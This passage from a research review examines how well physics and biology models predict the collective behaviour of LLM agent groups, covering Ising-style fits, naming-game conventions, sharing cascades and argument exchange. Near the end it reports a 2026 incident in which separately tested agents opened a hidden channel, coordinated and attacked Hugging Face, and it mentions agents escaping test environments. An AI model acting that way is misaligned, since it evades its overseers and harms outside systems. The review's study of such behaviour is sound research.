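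The exact shape of the curve matters more for the size limits. Whether 1,000 agents become unanimous depends on how often an agent gives rare answers, those that occur about once in a thousand times, and the fitted curve estimates this mostly from much more common answers. If an agent dissented 1% of the time however large the majority, its curve would look almost the same, but a group of 1,000 would have about ten dissenters at any time and would almost never be unanimous. The direct runs with GPT-4 Turbo, three with 500 agents and one with 1,000, are therefore better evidence than the fit, though there are very few of them.

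*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives evidence against the stronger claim that groups of agents belong to the same universality class as magnets. It measured how a group's greatest sensitivity to a small push grows with the size of the group, and found exponents that differed from model to model. One model had an exponent of 1.75, exactly the value for a two-dimensional Ising magnet, but the match was a coincidence, since its agents hardly influenced one another.

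### Agents that remember

Agents with a memory need a more detailed response function. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested such agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, using the naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if the letters match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent sees what happened in its last five meetings but isn't told in the prompt that it belongs to a group.

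Groups of 24 agents settled on a common letter with all four models tested, usually within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 did too. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference when their memory was empty.

Ashery and colleagues traced how groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents came to agree on the letter M when the only choices were Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is compatible with no preference. By the third meeting, the figure was 56.3%. The difference came from how the model responded to particular histories. An agent that first chose M and met a Q, then chose Q and met an M, next chose M 84.8% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, swapping them throughout this history would have made it choose Q just as often, but it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Since agents nearly always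 repeated a letter that had just produced a match, the small advantage for M grew until every agent used it.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias. In a sense the single agent already had the bias, but a test with an empty memory couldn't reveal it. Predicting the group requires measuring how the agent responds to every history it may encounter.

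The smallest committed minority that could overturn an established letter ranged from 2% of the group for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B, and depended on which letter was already in use. With Llama 3.1 70B, groups that started on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

### Replacing the model with a table

Live experiments with language models become too expensive in very large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by storing the model's response to every possible memory. With two words to choose from, a meeting can go in four ways, because each of the two agents can say either word. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can therefore be in

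1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different memory states. For each one, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and read off the probabilities that it assigned to the two words. In the simulation, an agent looks up its memory state in this table, picks a word at random with the stored probability, and adds the result of the meeting to its memory.

The table can replace the model only if it gives the same answers. An earlier version of the study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025), compared the two for 64 memory states, with 1,000 live answers for each state. The table and the model differed significantly at the 5% level in four states, and about three would do so by chance. In three comparisons, simulated groups also favoured the same word about as often as groups of live agents did.

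Flint and colleagues applied this method to four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. Llama agents had an initial preference for "Mexican" over "American", and groups chose "Mexican" even more often.
- It created new ones. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
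- It reversed them. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" at first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

A simpler theory, in which each agent has a fixed bias that doesn't depend on its memory, predicts only the first of these. The group's preference also depends on the model. With "her" and "his", agents based on all four models began with nearly the same preferences, but groups of Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B favoured "her" while groups of the other two favoured "his".

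Larger groups were more predictable. These are the results for GPT-4o with "White" and "African":

| Agents in the group | Share of agreeing groups that chose "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can establish either word. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and a slight bias towards one word decides the result. The size above which the same word always won ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". A test with 24 agents could therefore give a misleading picture of a much larger group. Quadir says in the university's announcement that the simulations went up to a million agents. The results at such sizes are still predictions from the table, because nobody has checked them with live groups.

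Flint and colleagues also developed a mean-field theory for very large groups. If x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, it changes at the rate

−x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term counts agents that leave state k, and the sum counts those that arrive. The product xᵢxⱼ assumes that the two agents who meet are uncorrelated, as Boltzmann assumed for molecules about to collide.

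The theory then predicts whether a group that agrees on a word will return to it after a small disturbance. For most models and words, agreement on the winning word was stable. Agreement on the other word was either unstable, or stable but out of reach for a large group whose agents start with empty memories. For Llama, agreement on either "less" or "more" was unstable, so a large group should never agree. The simulations showed the same thing. This prediction uses only the responses of a single agent, not the magnet equation.

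### What the tasks leave out

De Marzo told Dolan that the first study's setup had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". The naming game adds memory and points, but still has no correct answer. Dolan also describes a study in which Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia asked models simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third. The models always answered correctly alone, but often gave a wrong answer after reading that other participants had chosen it. So agents can follow a majority even when they can tell that it is wrong, although that study tested single agents, not groups.

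The agents also had little or no chance to reason before they answered. In the 2026 study by De Marzo and colleagues, the researchers switched off reasoning or set it to a minimum in the models that allowed this. In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, the agent had to give its word before its reason, so the researchers could read the probabilities directly. An agent that reasons first can write countless different arguments, and each may lead to a different probability. Researchers would have to estimate its response by sampling it repeatedly, which is slower but still possible.

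Conversation is a bigger obstacle because it allows far more possible inputs. With the ten letters that Ashery and colleagues used in their main experiment, a memory of five meetings has more than ten billion possible states, and free text has many more. Flint and colleagues also had agents add short justifications to their choices. Groups again developed new biases that grew stronger with group size, but the researchers could test fewer sizes and have not established whether reversals also occur. Agents that divide up work, use tools or know different things would have even more varied inputs, and none of these studies tested them.

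Every group also consisted of copies of one model. Predicting a mixed group would require a response function for each model, measured with the kind of messages the other models produce. Every agent had the same number of contacts, so one response function could work for all of them, as *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* points out about earlier work of this kind.

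## Do those predictions hold on networks, over time and in deployment?

Predictions based on one agent's responses hold on networks if researchers measure those responses for each number of contacts the agent may have. They hold less well when agents exchange arguments over several rounds. In that case, a fitted rule can forecast the mix of outcomes across many groups, but can only partly predict what a particular group will do. Agents in everyday use are even harder to predict because people also influence them.

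### A post that spreads through a network

On a social network, unlike in a well-mixed group, one agent may follow three accounts and another 150. Fabian Baumann and Michele Starnini studied how this matters in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all using the small model Mistral 7B. A few agents start by sharing a post. Whenever more of the accounts an agent follows have shared it, a program sends the agent a prompt with the number of those accounts that support the post, and the agent decides whether to share it too. An agent that declines can reconsider if more of those accounts share the post, but it can't undo a share. The cascade ends after a round in which no new agents share the post.

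The four posts, such as "Migration must be stopped," were about contested political topics. To measure the model's response, Baumann and Starnini varied the total number of contacts, using 147 different values between 1 and 155. For each total, they asked the model 200 times about each possible number of contacts sharing the post. This took about two million queries per post.

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it. The probability was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The number of sharers alone doesn't determine the response either. The table shows the point at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share:

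| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

The prompt gave the agents both numbers, so they did not have to count. Counting can matter when agents see a long list instead. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of opinions, and the model's tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew. Adding the totals to the list stopped this weakening. The way a platform displays other agents' choices can therefore change the response researchers need to measure.

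### Why an average response mispredicts the cascade

Using one curve for all agents, regardless of how many contacts they have, would take much less work. Baumann and Starnini built such a curve by averaging their measurements, giving equal weight to each number of contacts that occurs in the network, however many agents have it. They tested it on a network where most agents have three to five contacts but a few have more than a hundred. Agents with ten or more contacts make up only 11% of this network but carry 94% of the weight in the average. They also need a smaller fraction of their contacts to share a post before they do, so the average curve makes the typical agent far too willing to share. It predicted that a post would take over the network from almost no initial sharers. In the full simulations, between 5.6% and 14.7% of the agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach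 half the network.

The averaged curve can also predict too little sharing. On a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, posts had to spread through agents with few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun," the agent shared it with a probability of 0.82, but the averaged curve gave 0.45. The averaged curve therefore failed to predict a cascade that grew from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%. For the other three posts on the same network, it predicted too much sharing, so no correction based on the network alone could fix both errors.

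Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts did not remove the error. Using the response from one large group, as earlier studies had done, did not remove it either. Baumann and Starnini tested this by giving every agent the response they had measured with 155 contacts. When they matched the fraction of sharers, posts spread everywhere from even the smallest start, but when they matched the number of sharers, posts hardly spread at all.

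Predictions based on an average agent go wrong when agents see different things and their response is not a straight line. Suppose agents share only when more than 50% of their contacts have shared, and half of them see 10% while the other half see 70%. Half the agents would share, but an average agent, which sees 40%, would not. Itkin measured this effect with responses from the model DeepSeek in a simulated economy, where each agent received its own slightly wrong version of the same economic signal. As the population grew, the average-agent model's error kept falling for spending decisions, where the response was nearly straight. But it stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents for decisions about whether to work, where the response was strongly curved. Itkin had predicted that the error would fall in both cases and worked out the explanation afterwards.

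### Why the full measurement works

A table of measured probabilities describes an agent completely, as it did in the well-mixed groups without memory. Here each entry, f(m, k), is the probability that an agent shares the post on one occasion when m of its k contacts have shared it.

Baumann and Starnini needed two further steps to predict a cascade from this table. An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share, so the probability that it has done so is

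1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Five chances at 10% each, for example, add up to 41%. The next step is a mean-field calculation. Let s be the fraction of agents that start the post and q the probability that a given contact ends up sharing it. Then

q = s + (1 − s)A(q),

where A(q) is the probability that a contact who did not start the post shares it, if each of that contact's other contacts has shared with probability q. The calculation starts from q = 0 and repeats until q stops changing. A(q) gives more weight to well-connected agents, because more links lead to them.

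The results closely matched the full simulations, including the number of initial sharers at which a post took off. Near that point, each additional sharer leads to almost one more, so small errors in f have large effects. Predicting whether a post will take off therefore requires the most precise measurements. One post, about defunding the police, spread slightly earlier than predicted. On the two networks without large hubs, its cascades were even closer to the prediction from the averaged curve.

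As in the well-mixed groups, the agreement is not surprising. The failure of the measurements that needed fewer queries is more useful to know about, although it comes from one small model, one prompt and four posts. The networks were also artificial, and an agent's contacts were seldom linked to one another, whereas friends in a real network often are. The number of queries is another obstacle, since it grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

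### Agents that exchange arguments

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied agents that give reasons for their choices. They ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents, using GPT-4o-mini and small models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each community discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement. In each of eight rounds, the agents chose a side and sent their neighbours a two-sentence message with their main reason. Links were either friendly or unfriendly, and each agent saw the messages it received sorted by whether it tended to agree or disagree with their source.

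El and colleagues fitted a rule much like the one for atoms in a magnet. An agent chooses +1 in the next round with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(aF + bU + g))),

where F is the sum of its friendly neighbours' current opinions, U is the same sum for its unfriendly neighbours, and g is the agent's own leaning on the question. Each opinion counts as +1 or −1. The researchers estimated g from numerical summaries of the question and of the personality or expertise they had assigned to the agent. The weights a and b have to be separate. With a single strength for both kinds of link, the rule did little better than chance for some models.

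In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, b was positive, meaning that agents moved towards even the neighbours they usually disagreed with, though less strongly than towards friendly ones. This helps to explain why most groups moved towards consensus instead of splitting into two lasting camps. El and colleagues also varied the temperature in the fitted rule, as one would for a magnet. For every model and question type, the real agents were on the ordered side of the transition, where an undecided group is unstable. This fits the observation that agents started with weak opinions and became more certain as they talked.

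### From one round to eight

Agents rarely changed their minds, so a rule that always predicts "no change" would often be right. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the separate accuracies for agents that switched to +1, switched to −1, stayed at +1 and stayed at −1. For a single round, always predicting "no change" scores 50%.

| Groups | One round ahead | Rollout from the start |
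|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, four models | 75–86% | 61–77% |
| 64 mixed agents, political statements | 82% | 70% |
| 64 mixed agents, mathematics | 80% | 67% |

Half of the agents in the mixed groups used GPT-5.6-sol and half used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A single rule predicted the two models about equally well, so mixed groups may be easier to predict than feared. On questions it had not been fitted to, the rule was also the most accurate of those tested. But its advantage sometimes disappeared in rollouts. For Gemma agents on new mathematics problems, it scored 81% for one round, compared with 73% for a mean-field rule that ignored the network. Over the full run, both scored 68%.

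The rule uses only the side each message takes, not its argument. The arguments probably matter, because agents with the correct answer influenced their friendly neighbours more than agents with the wrong one in all four models. Groups also moved from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse. But discussion can also add a bias. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right, and the share of Gemma groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96%.

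Chance also limits the predictions. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, network and question, and the runs often ended differently. One run might keep its initial majority while another ended evenly split. Even a perfect rule could not predict a run's outcome, because the runs differed only in the model's random choices.

The mix of outcomes was more predictable. El and colleagues sorted the groups into five types, such as those that kept their majority and those that reversed it. They then ran the fitted rule from the real starting opinions, drawing each choice at random. The predicted share of each type was off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics, and the largest error was about 10. The predictions were this close even though the rule overestimated how many agents would keep changing sides.

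### How good steps make a bad forecast

In a rollout, each prediction builds on the ones before it, so errors can add up. Itkin derives a limit on how much. If each step adds an error of at most ε to the group's average opinion, and an existing error grows by a factor of at most L per step, then the error after T steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

L is a feedback gain. For ε = 0.02 and eight rounds, the limit on the error is 0.04 if L is 0.5, 0.16 if L is 1, and 0.99 if L is 1.5. On a scale from −1 to +1, an error of 0.99 is the difference between an even split and near-unanimity. In the magnet equation with β = 1.5, the gain falls from 1.5 at an even split to about 0.39 once the group has taken a side. A forecast is therefore most sensitive to small errors at the start, and if one sends the simulated group to the wrong side, the group will usually stay there.

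Errors in the same direction distort group predictions the most, so a surrogate model can predict individuals better but the group worse. Suppose surrogate A puts the probability of agreeing 0.10 too high for half the agents and 0.10 too low for the others, while surrogate B puts it 0.05 too high for everyone. B is closer for every agent, but its errors shift the group's predicted average opinion by 0.10 in a single round, whereas A's errors cancel out.

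Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 of El and colleagues' runs to see how often better individual predictions led to better group forecasts. Surrogates that used the neighbours' opinions predicted the next round better than those that used only the group's average, in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. They also forecast the group's average opinion better in 14 of the 16. One of the two exceptions was Llama agents that discussed new political statements on a new type of network:

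| What the surrogate knows about other agents | One-step error (log loss) | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Here, each improvement in predicting individuals made the group forecast worse. Itkin chose this case after seeing the results because the reversal was especially clear, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not that they are common.

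Itkin then ran a stricter test, fixing the surrogates, comparisons and scoring before collecting any responses. Groups of 16 or 64 agents, based on either Gemma or Qwen, discussed 24 new statements. In earlier runs, adding past opinions had made forecasts from the starting state worse for Gemma and better for Qwen. The new runs confirmed neither effect.

When the surrogates could also use the first three rounds, past opinions did improve the forecasts of the next three rounds for Qwen. But a much simpler model also did very well, using only the probability that an agent that agrees now will agree in the next round and the same probability for an agent that disagrees now. Its mean squared error for Qwen groups was 0.014, compared with 0.144 for a network surrogate that Itkin had fitted to the same three rounds. A complicated model of a group can therefore seem successful only because nobody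 has compared it with a simple one.

Real groups can amplify errors as well. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) describes a game in which each player picks a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the total is too high or too low, and in some games by how much. If three players each correct the whole error, the total overshoots by twice the original error. When groups of older models knew the size of the error, they corrected 139% of it on average, and their totals often swung back and forth around the target. Testing a single agent would not reveal this problem, because an agent playing alone should correct the whole error.

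### Agents in everyday use

The forecasts by Baumann and Starnini, El and colleagues, and Itkin were all for simulated groups. Agents in everyday use may have memories and different personalities, and they can see who wrote a message as well as its content. Their networks also change as accounts join and leave. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such features to the measurement one at a time, first a separate response for each personality and then one that depends on the agent's history, until the predictions match the simulations. The gap that remains at each step shows how much the missing information matters. Forecasts are also needed outside social media, since in 2026 AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

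El and colleagues propose applying their analysis to data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where researchers can watch them interact outside the laboratory. These data are hard to interpret because a post that looks like a response to other agents may be one that the agent's owner told it to write. Agents that use the same model may also express the same opinion without having seen each other's posts. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists human intervention, platform design, the mix of models and timing among the causes that observation alone can't separate. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict how a topic will spread on such a platform but misidentify the cause.

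Pierucci and colleagues propose experiments to separate these causes. They use "agentic microphysics" to mean the study of local interactions in which one agent's output becomes another's input. Researchers would choose a collective risk, such as herding or collusion, and state which interaction rules they think are enough to produce it. They would then build a group with those rules to see whether the behaviour appears. They could change what agents can see, what they remember or whether they act in turn, to find out which rules matter and test ways to prevent the behaviour. Finally, they would compare the results with data from deployed agents.

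Their own example is a simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook. Agents without memory looked through 48 items, shown in a new random order on every visit, and chose which to endorse. In some runs the agents couldn't see earlier endorsements, in others they saw those that had built up naturally, and in others they saw numbers the experimenters had set.

The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items in the feed, even when items far down the list appeared very popular. Among the first few, an item with at least one visible endorsement was more likely to gain another, but additional endorsements had no systematic further effect. An attacker who controlled the ranking could therefore direct the attention of many agents at once without persuasive content or fake popularity. Hiding the number of endorsements would not prevent this, but showing each agent the items in a different order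 might.

Pierucci and colleagues give few details of the experiment and don't compare its result with activity on Moltbook itself. The full study is unpublished. Still, the result contrasts with Baumann and Starnini's cascades, where the number of contacts who had shared a post could move an agent's probability of sharing it from almost zero to almost one. Those agents decided whether to share a single post, whereas the agents in the news feed had 48 items to choose from. Responses measured one post at a time may therefore not predict what agents do in a feed.

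## Are living systems the only relevant precedent for multi-agent AI?

Physical systems are a relevant precedent too. Researchers have used the equation for a magnet to predict what some groups of AI agents would do. But those agents had no memory and made one simple choice. For agents with long memories and conflicting goals, animals and people may be the better guide. Nobody seems to have tested this by applying models from physics and models of living systems to the same AI data.

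### What makes a precedent relevant

To be relevant, a precedent must share the feature that drives the behaviour and yield a testable prediction about AI agents. Overall similarity matters much less. For example, an AI agent has little in common with a web browser, but both may resend unanswered requests, and these repeated requests keep an overloaded server overloaded.

Requiring a checkable prediction rules out comparisons that would fit any system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies a similar test to groups, counting a group as an agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. One example is a learning program with two parts, an "actor" and a "critic". The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic's only goal is to predict rewards accurately. Neither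 part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like an agent that does.

Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that one can describe anything as pursuing a goal if every outcome satisfies that goal equally. Such a description can never be proved wrong, because it predicts nothing. Talk of swarms, tribes and phase transitions can become empty in the same way.

### The case for animals and people

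AI agents pursue goals, learn, use language, anticipate one another and may form norms. Animals and people, unlike particles, do at least some of these things. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) therefore propose studying machines much as biologists study animals. They adapt four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves and how it evolved. For a trading program, the answers might be the rule that triggers a sale, the data the program learned from, the profit that keeps it in use, and the older programs its developers copied.

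Rahwan and colleagues also criticise most research on animal groups and robot swarms for explaining only how simple parts produce complex wholes. Many animals and AI agents are not simple. Machines may learn from one another and from people, and what they learn could build up over generations into something like a culture. The same criticism applies to using magnets as a precedent, because their atoms do not learn.

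Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, look for precedents in cells as well as animals. Following the psychologist William James, they treat intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. A kidney tubule in a newt, for example, is normally a ring of eight to ten cells. If experimenters make the cells larger, fewer form the ring, and if the cells are huge, a single one bends round on itself to make the same tube. A system's "cognitive light cone" is Pezzulo and Levin's term for the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. They argue that cells enlarge their light cones by sharing electrical signals.

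By analogy, a group of connected AI agents might pursue larger goals than any of its members. But Pezzulo and Levin mainly want to improve how people build machines. Their five design principles, such as autonomy at every scale and constant signalling between levels, do not predict what a particular group of agents will do. (Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that wants to develop bio-inspired AI.) One could still test the analogy by replacing half the agents in a working group with weaker ones and seeing whether the remaining agents compensate, as the newt's cells do.

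### Swarms, tribes and institutions

Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that human groups are a better comparison for multi-agent AI than insect swarms. He explains that members of a swarm react only to their neighbours, as ants follow a scent, whereas members of a tribe share knowledge. Tribe members imitate their peers, which creates norms; emulate people with prestige, which creates ideals worth making sacrifices for; and preserve the ways of the past, which creates institutions.

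Morris applies this to an incident in July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing separately from one another found a way to exchange messages and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents agreed on common commands, and one persuaded others to risk their computing budgets for the group. When impersonators appeared, the agents created identity badges. Morris sees the same steps in the evolution of human culture.

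This account came after the events, so it did not predict them. Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the naming-game study of language models, gives a plainer explanation in *AI: the swarm is here* (2026): "This was not an awakening. It was coordination." In Baronchelli's view, the agents needed only an objective, useful skills, opportunities in their environment and a way to share information. They had also learned from a vast amount of writing about human groups, so they may have copied their badges and commands from people.

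Morris notes that a few compromised members can lead a whole swarm astray, because each member follows its neighbours. If tribes differ from swarms in this respect, a group that checks identities should be harder to mislead. Researchers could test this prediction by planting the same number of false agents in groups with and without identity checks.

The argument from institutions is harder to use for prediction. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch, so fewer may turn back next time. Well-behaved agents could lose out to badly behaved ones in the same way. Norms, reputation and law encourage restraint among people, but Bariach and Law say agents have no such "social fabric" yet. If so, human societies are a poor guide to how agents will behave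 now.

Human institutions may be a more useful model for what to build. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, suggests governing AI agents as markets are governed, with different institutions holding different powers, instead of leaving each platform to govern its own agents. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, discuss with the philosopher Christian List the possibility that the law might treat a swarm similarly to an organisation. People already speak of firms and states as agents with beliefs and goals, and the law already deals with organisations as well as individuals.

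### A number from human experiments

Experiments with people suggest a threshold that can be tested in AI agents. In 2015 Damon Centola and Baronchelli found that groups of people settle on a shared name when they play the naming game, in which random pairs try to match each other's choice. In 2018 Centola and colleagues added committed players who always proposed a rival name, and groups switched to it once these players made up between 21% and 25% of the group. The simplest prediction for AI agents is that they too will always agree on a name, and that committed agents making up just under a quarter of the group can change it.

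Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested both parts of this prediction on twelve open-weight models. Each group had 24 agents, which chose from ten names and remembered their last five meetings. Groups based on ten of the twelve models usually or always formed a convention. Nine of those ten also went through the test with committed agents:

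| Smallest tested minority that changed the name in at least half the runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| None, even at 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |

No model's listed tipping point is in the human range, partly because the tested minority sizes seem to have been ten percentage points apart. A model listed at 30% could tip anywhere between 20% and 30%, so the human figure could be right for two of the nine models, but not for the other seven. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) measures the tipping point more precisely, to about one percentage point, using 200 runs for each minority size.

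### Why the human number does not carry over

The tipping point should depend on memory. In a simple model of the human game, an ordinary player uses whichever name came up more often in the last M meetings. Let c be the committed share of the group and q the share of all proposals that use the rival name. In a large well-mixed group,

q = c + (1 − c)F(q),

where F(q) is the probability that more than half of a player's last M meetings produced the rival name. For M = 5, this is

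F(q) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

With M = 5, the equation has a solution with a small q if c is below about 16.5%, so the old name survives. If c is higher, the only solution is q = 1 and everyone switches. With M = 11, the limit rises to about 24%, which is within the human range. The same account of human behaviour therefore predicts that agents with a memory of five meetings will tip at about 16.5%, rather than within the human range.

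This fits the two models that tipped at 20%, since their true threshold may be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The other seven were harder to move from the old name than the model predicts. Small group size doesn't explain this, because chance should make a group of 24 easier to overturn than a very large one.

Tipping points vary among people as well. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, who predicted where a group would tip from measurable features of its members. Researchers can therefore fairly use the human precedent by measuring the same features in AI agents and recalculating the tipping point. Ashery and colleagues wrote in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the tipping they saw in language models matched predictions from human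 experiments. The match holds for the existence of a tipping point but not for its position, which ranged from 2% to 67% in their study.

Agents may also reach agreement differently from people. Copies of one model tend to favour the same name from the start, so they have less to negotiate. When Bin Tareaf showed each agent the names in a different order, groups based on seven of eight models still agreed in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Groups based on the eighth model agreed in only two of three runs.

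### Agents that have read about people

Bin Tareaf also tested the models in a game in which four players repeatedly decide how many of their 20 points to put into a common pool. People typically start by contributing about half and give less as the game goes on. In the first round, eight of eleven models came within ten percentage points of the human figure. By the tenth round, none did, and seven of the eleven were contributing more than at the start.

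Contributions in the same game fell from 48% to 7% under a simple rule based on human players, who tend to contribute if others do. People's contributions fall in much the same way. So a model derived from living players predicted people well but not the AI agents. Agreement in the first round did not mean that later rounds would also agree.

Even when agents behave like people, the reason may be that their training data described the experiment. Bin Tareaf tested this with a game in which one player offers another a share of 100 points. A player who refuses normally gets nothing, but in one version got 40 points, so the best choice was to refuse any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models set its minimum correctly. Among the others, Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, when refusing would have earned it 40. People often refuse offers below about a third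 of the total, so the model was probably following a human pattern from its training data instead of the game's scoring.

The results come from small models that ran on a single consumer graphics card, mostly without reasoning before they answered. The only model that placed its limit correctly was also the only one trained to reason. Stronger agents may therefore follow incentives more closely, but one model is very little evidence.

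### The case for machines and matter

AI agents also resemble components, in that engineers can copy them, reset them and ask them the same question thousands of times. The agents run on networks with queues and time limits, and follow protocols that designers can change. An agent's memory can be plain text. *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* explains that the program behind an agent stores the results of earlier steps and includes a summary of them in each new prompt. A researcher can read, edit or delete this text, but cannot do the same with a bee's memory.

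Johnson uses this control. In an AI group, researchers can change one variable at a time: the differences between individuals, their ability to learn, their tendency to form groups, or the scarcity of what they compete for. These variables are entangled in fish schools, locust swarms and honeybee colonies, because researchers can't rerun a group with identical brains. Isolating one of them in a human society would be unethical and practically impossible.

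This shows that AI groups are easier to study, but not that they behave like machines, since a group that researchers can fully control could still act like a human crowd. Johnson also draws on human precedents, naming the groups of agents after the tribes in the novel *Lord of the Flies* and reporting that people's behaviour in financial markets and congressional voting varies along the same scale as the agents' dispositions. Researchers can use their control over AI groups to check predictions from any of these precedents.

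Developers can change the rules for a group of AI agents without knowing what the change will do. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that developers still design groups of language-model agents largely by trial and error. Biological swarms and human civilisations inspired these groups, but Fan and colleagues want to test each design choice as an engineer would. They propose dividing the group's performance by that of a single agent with the same total computing budget. If five agents solve 60 of 100 problems and one agent with their combined budget solves 66, the result is 60/66, or about 0.91, so the single agent is the better choice.

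The July incident exposed a weakness in non-living precedents. Atoms can't choose new neighbours, and models of magnets and power grids usually start from a fixed map of connections. The agents in the incident were supposed to have no connections, so a model using the official map would have predicted no collective behaviour. Human groups would have been a better warning, because people often find new ways to communicate when someone cuts them off.

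### Comparing the precedents

| Feature | Magnets | Computer networks | Competing programs | Animal groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical parts | Yes | Often | Sometimes | No, but similar | No |
| Memory | No | Queues, timers and caches | Past prices or results | Yes | Long, with written records |
| Learning | No | Rarely | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Anticipation of others | No | No | Limited | Some | Yes |
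| Language | No | Fixed message formats | Rarely | Signals | Yes |
| Rules designers can change | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through laws and institutions |
| AI groups it fits best | Copies that make one simple choice without memory | Agents that share servers and retry failed requests | Agents that set prices or compete for a resource | Agents that follow their neighbours or shared traces | Agents with long memories, reputations and conflicting goals |

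The bottom row follows from shared features. Of these matches, the one with magnets has the best evidence, and the one with human groups is mostly untested.

Groups of AI agents can have identical members that use language, a combination found in none of the precedents. This matters even in a simple vote. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A majority of 101 copies of a model with the same 60% accuracy is right only 60% of the time if the copies all make the same mistakes. A designer who relied on findings about human crowds would greatly overestimate the accuracy of the copies' vote.

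Copying also allows sudden changes that animals can't make. Rahwan and colleagues note that a software update can change the behaviour of millions of driverless cars at once, whereas animals inherit their traits from two parents. A faulty update to a computer network is a closer precedent for this kind of change than evolution is.

### Does the magnet count?

Living systems are not the only relevant precedent, and one successful prediction from a non-living system is enough to show this. The equation for a magnet correctly predicted the behaviour of groups of agents stuck in a state that went against their own bias, in a test it could have failed. The agents' task was artificial, but each agent responded to the average of the others, which is also what drives a magnet's behaviour.

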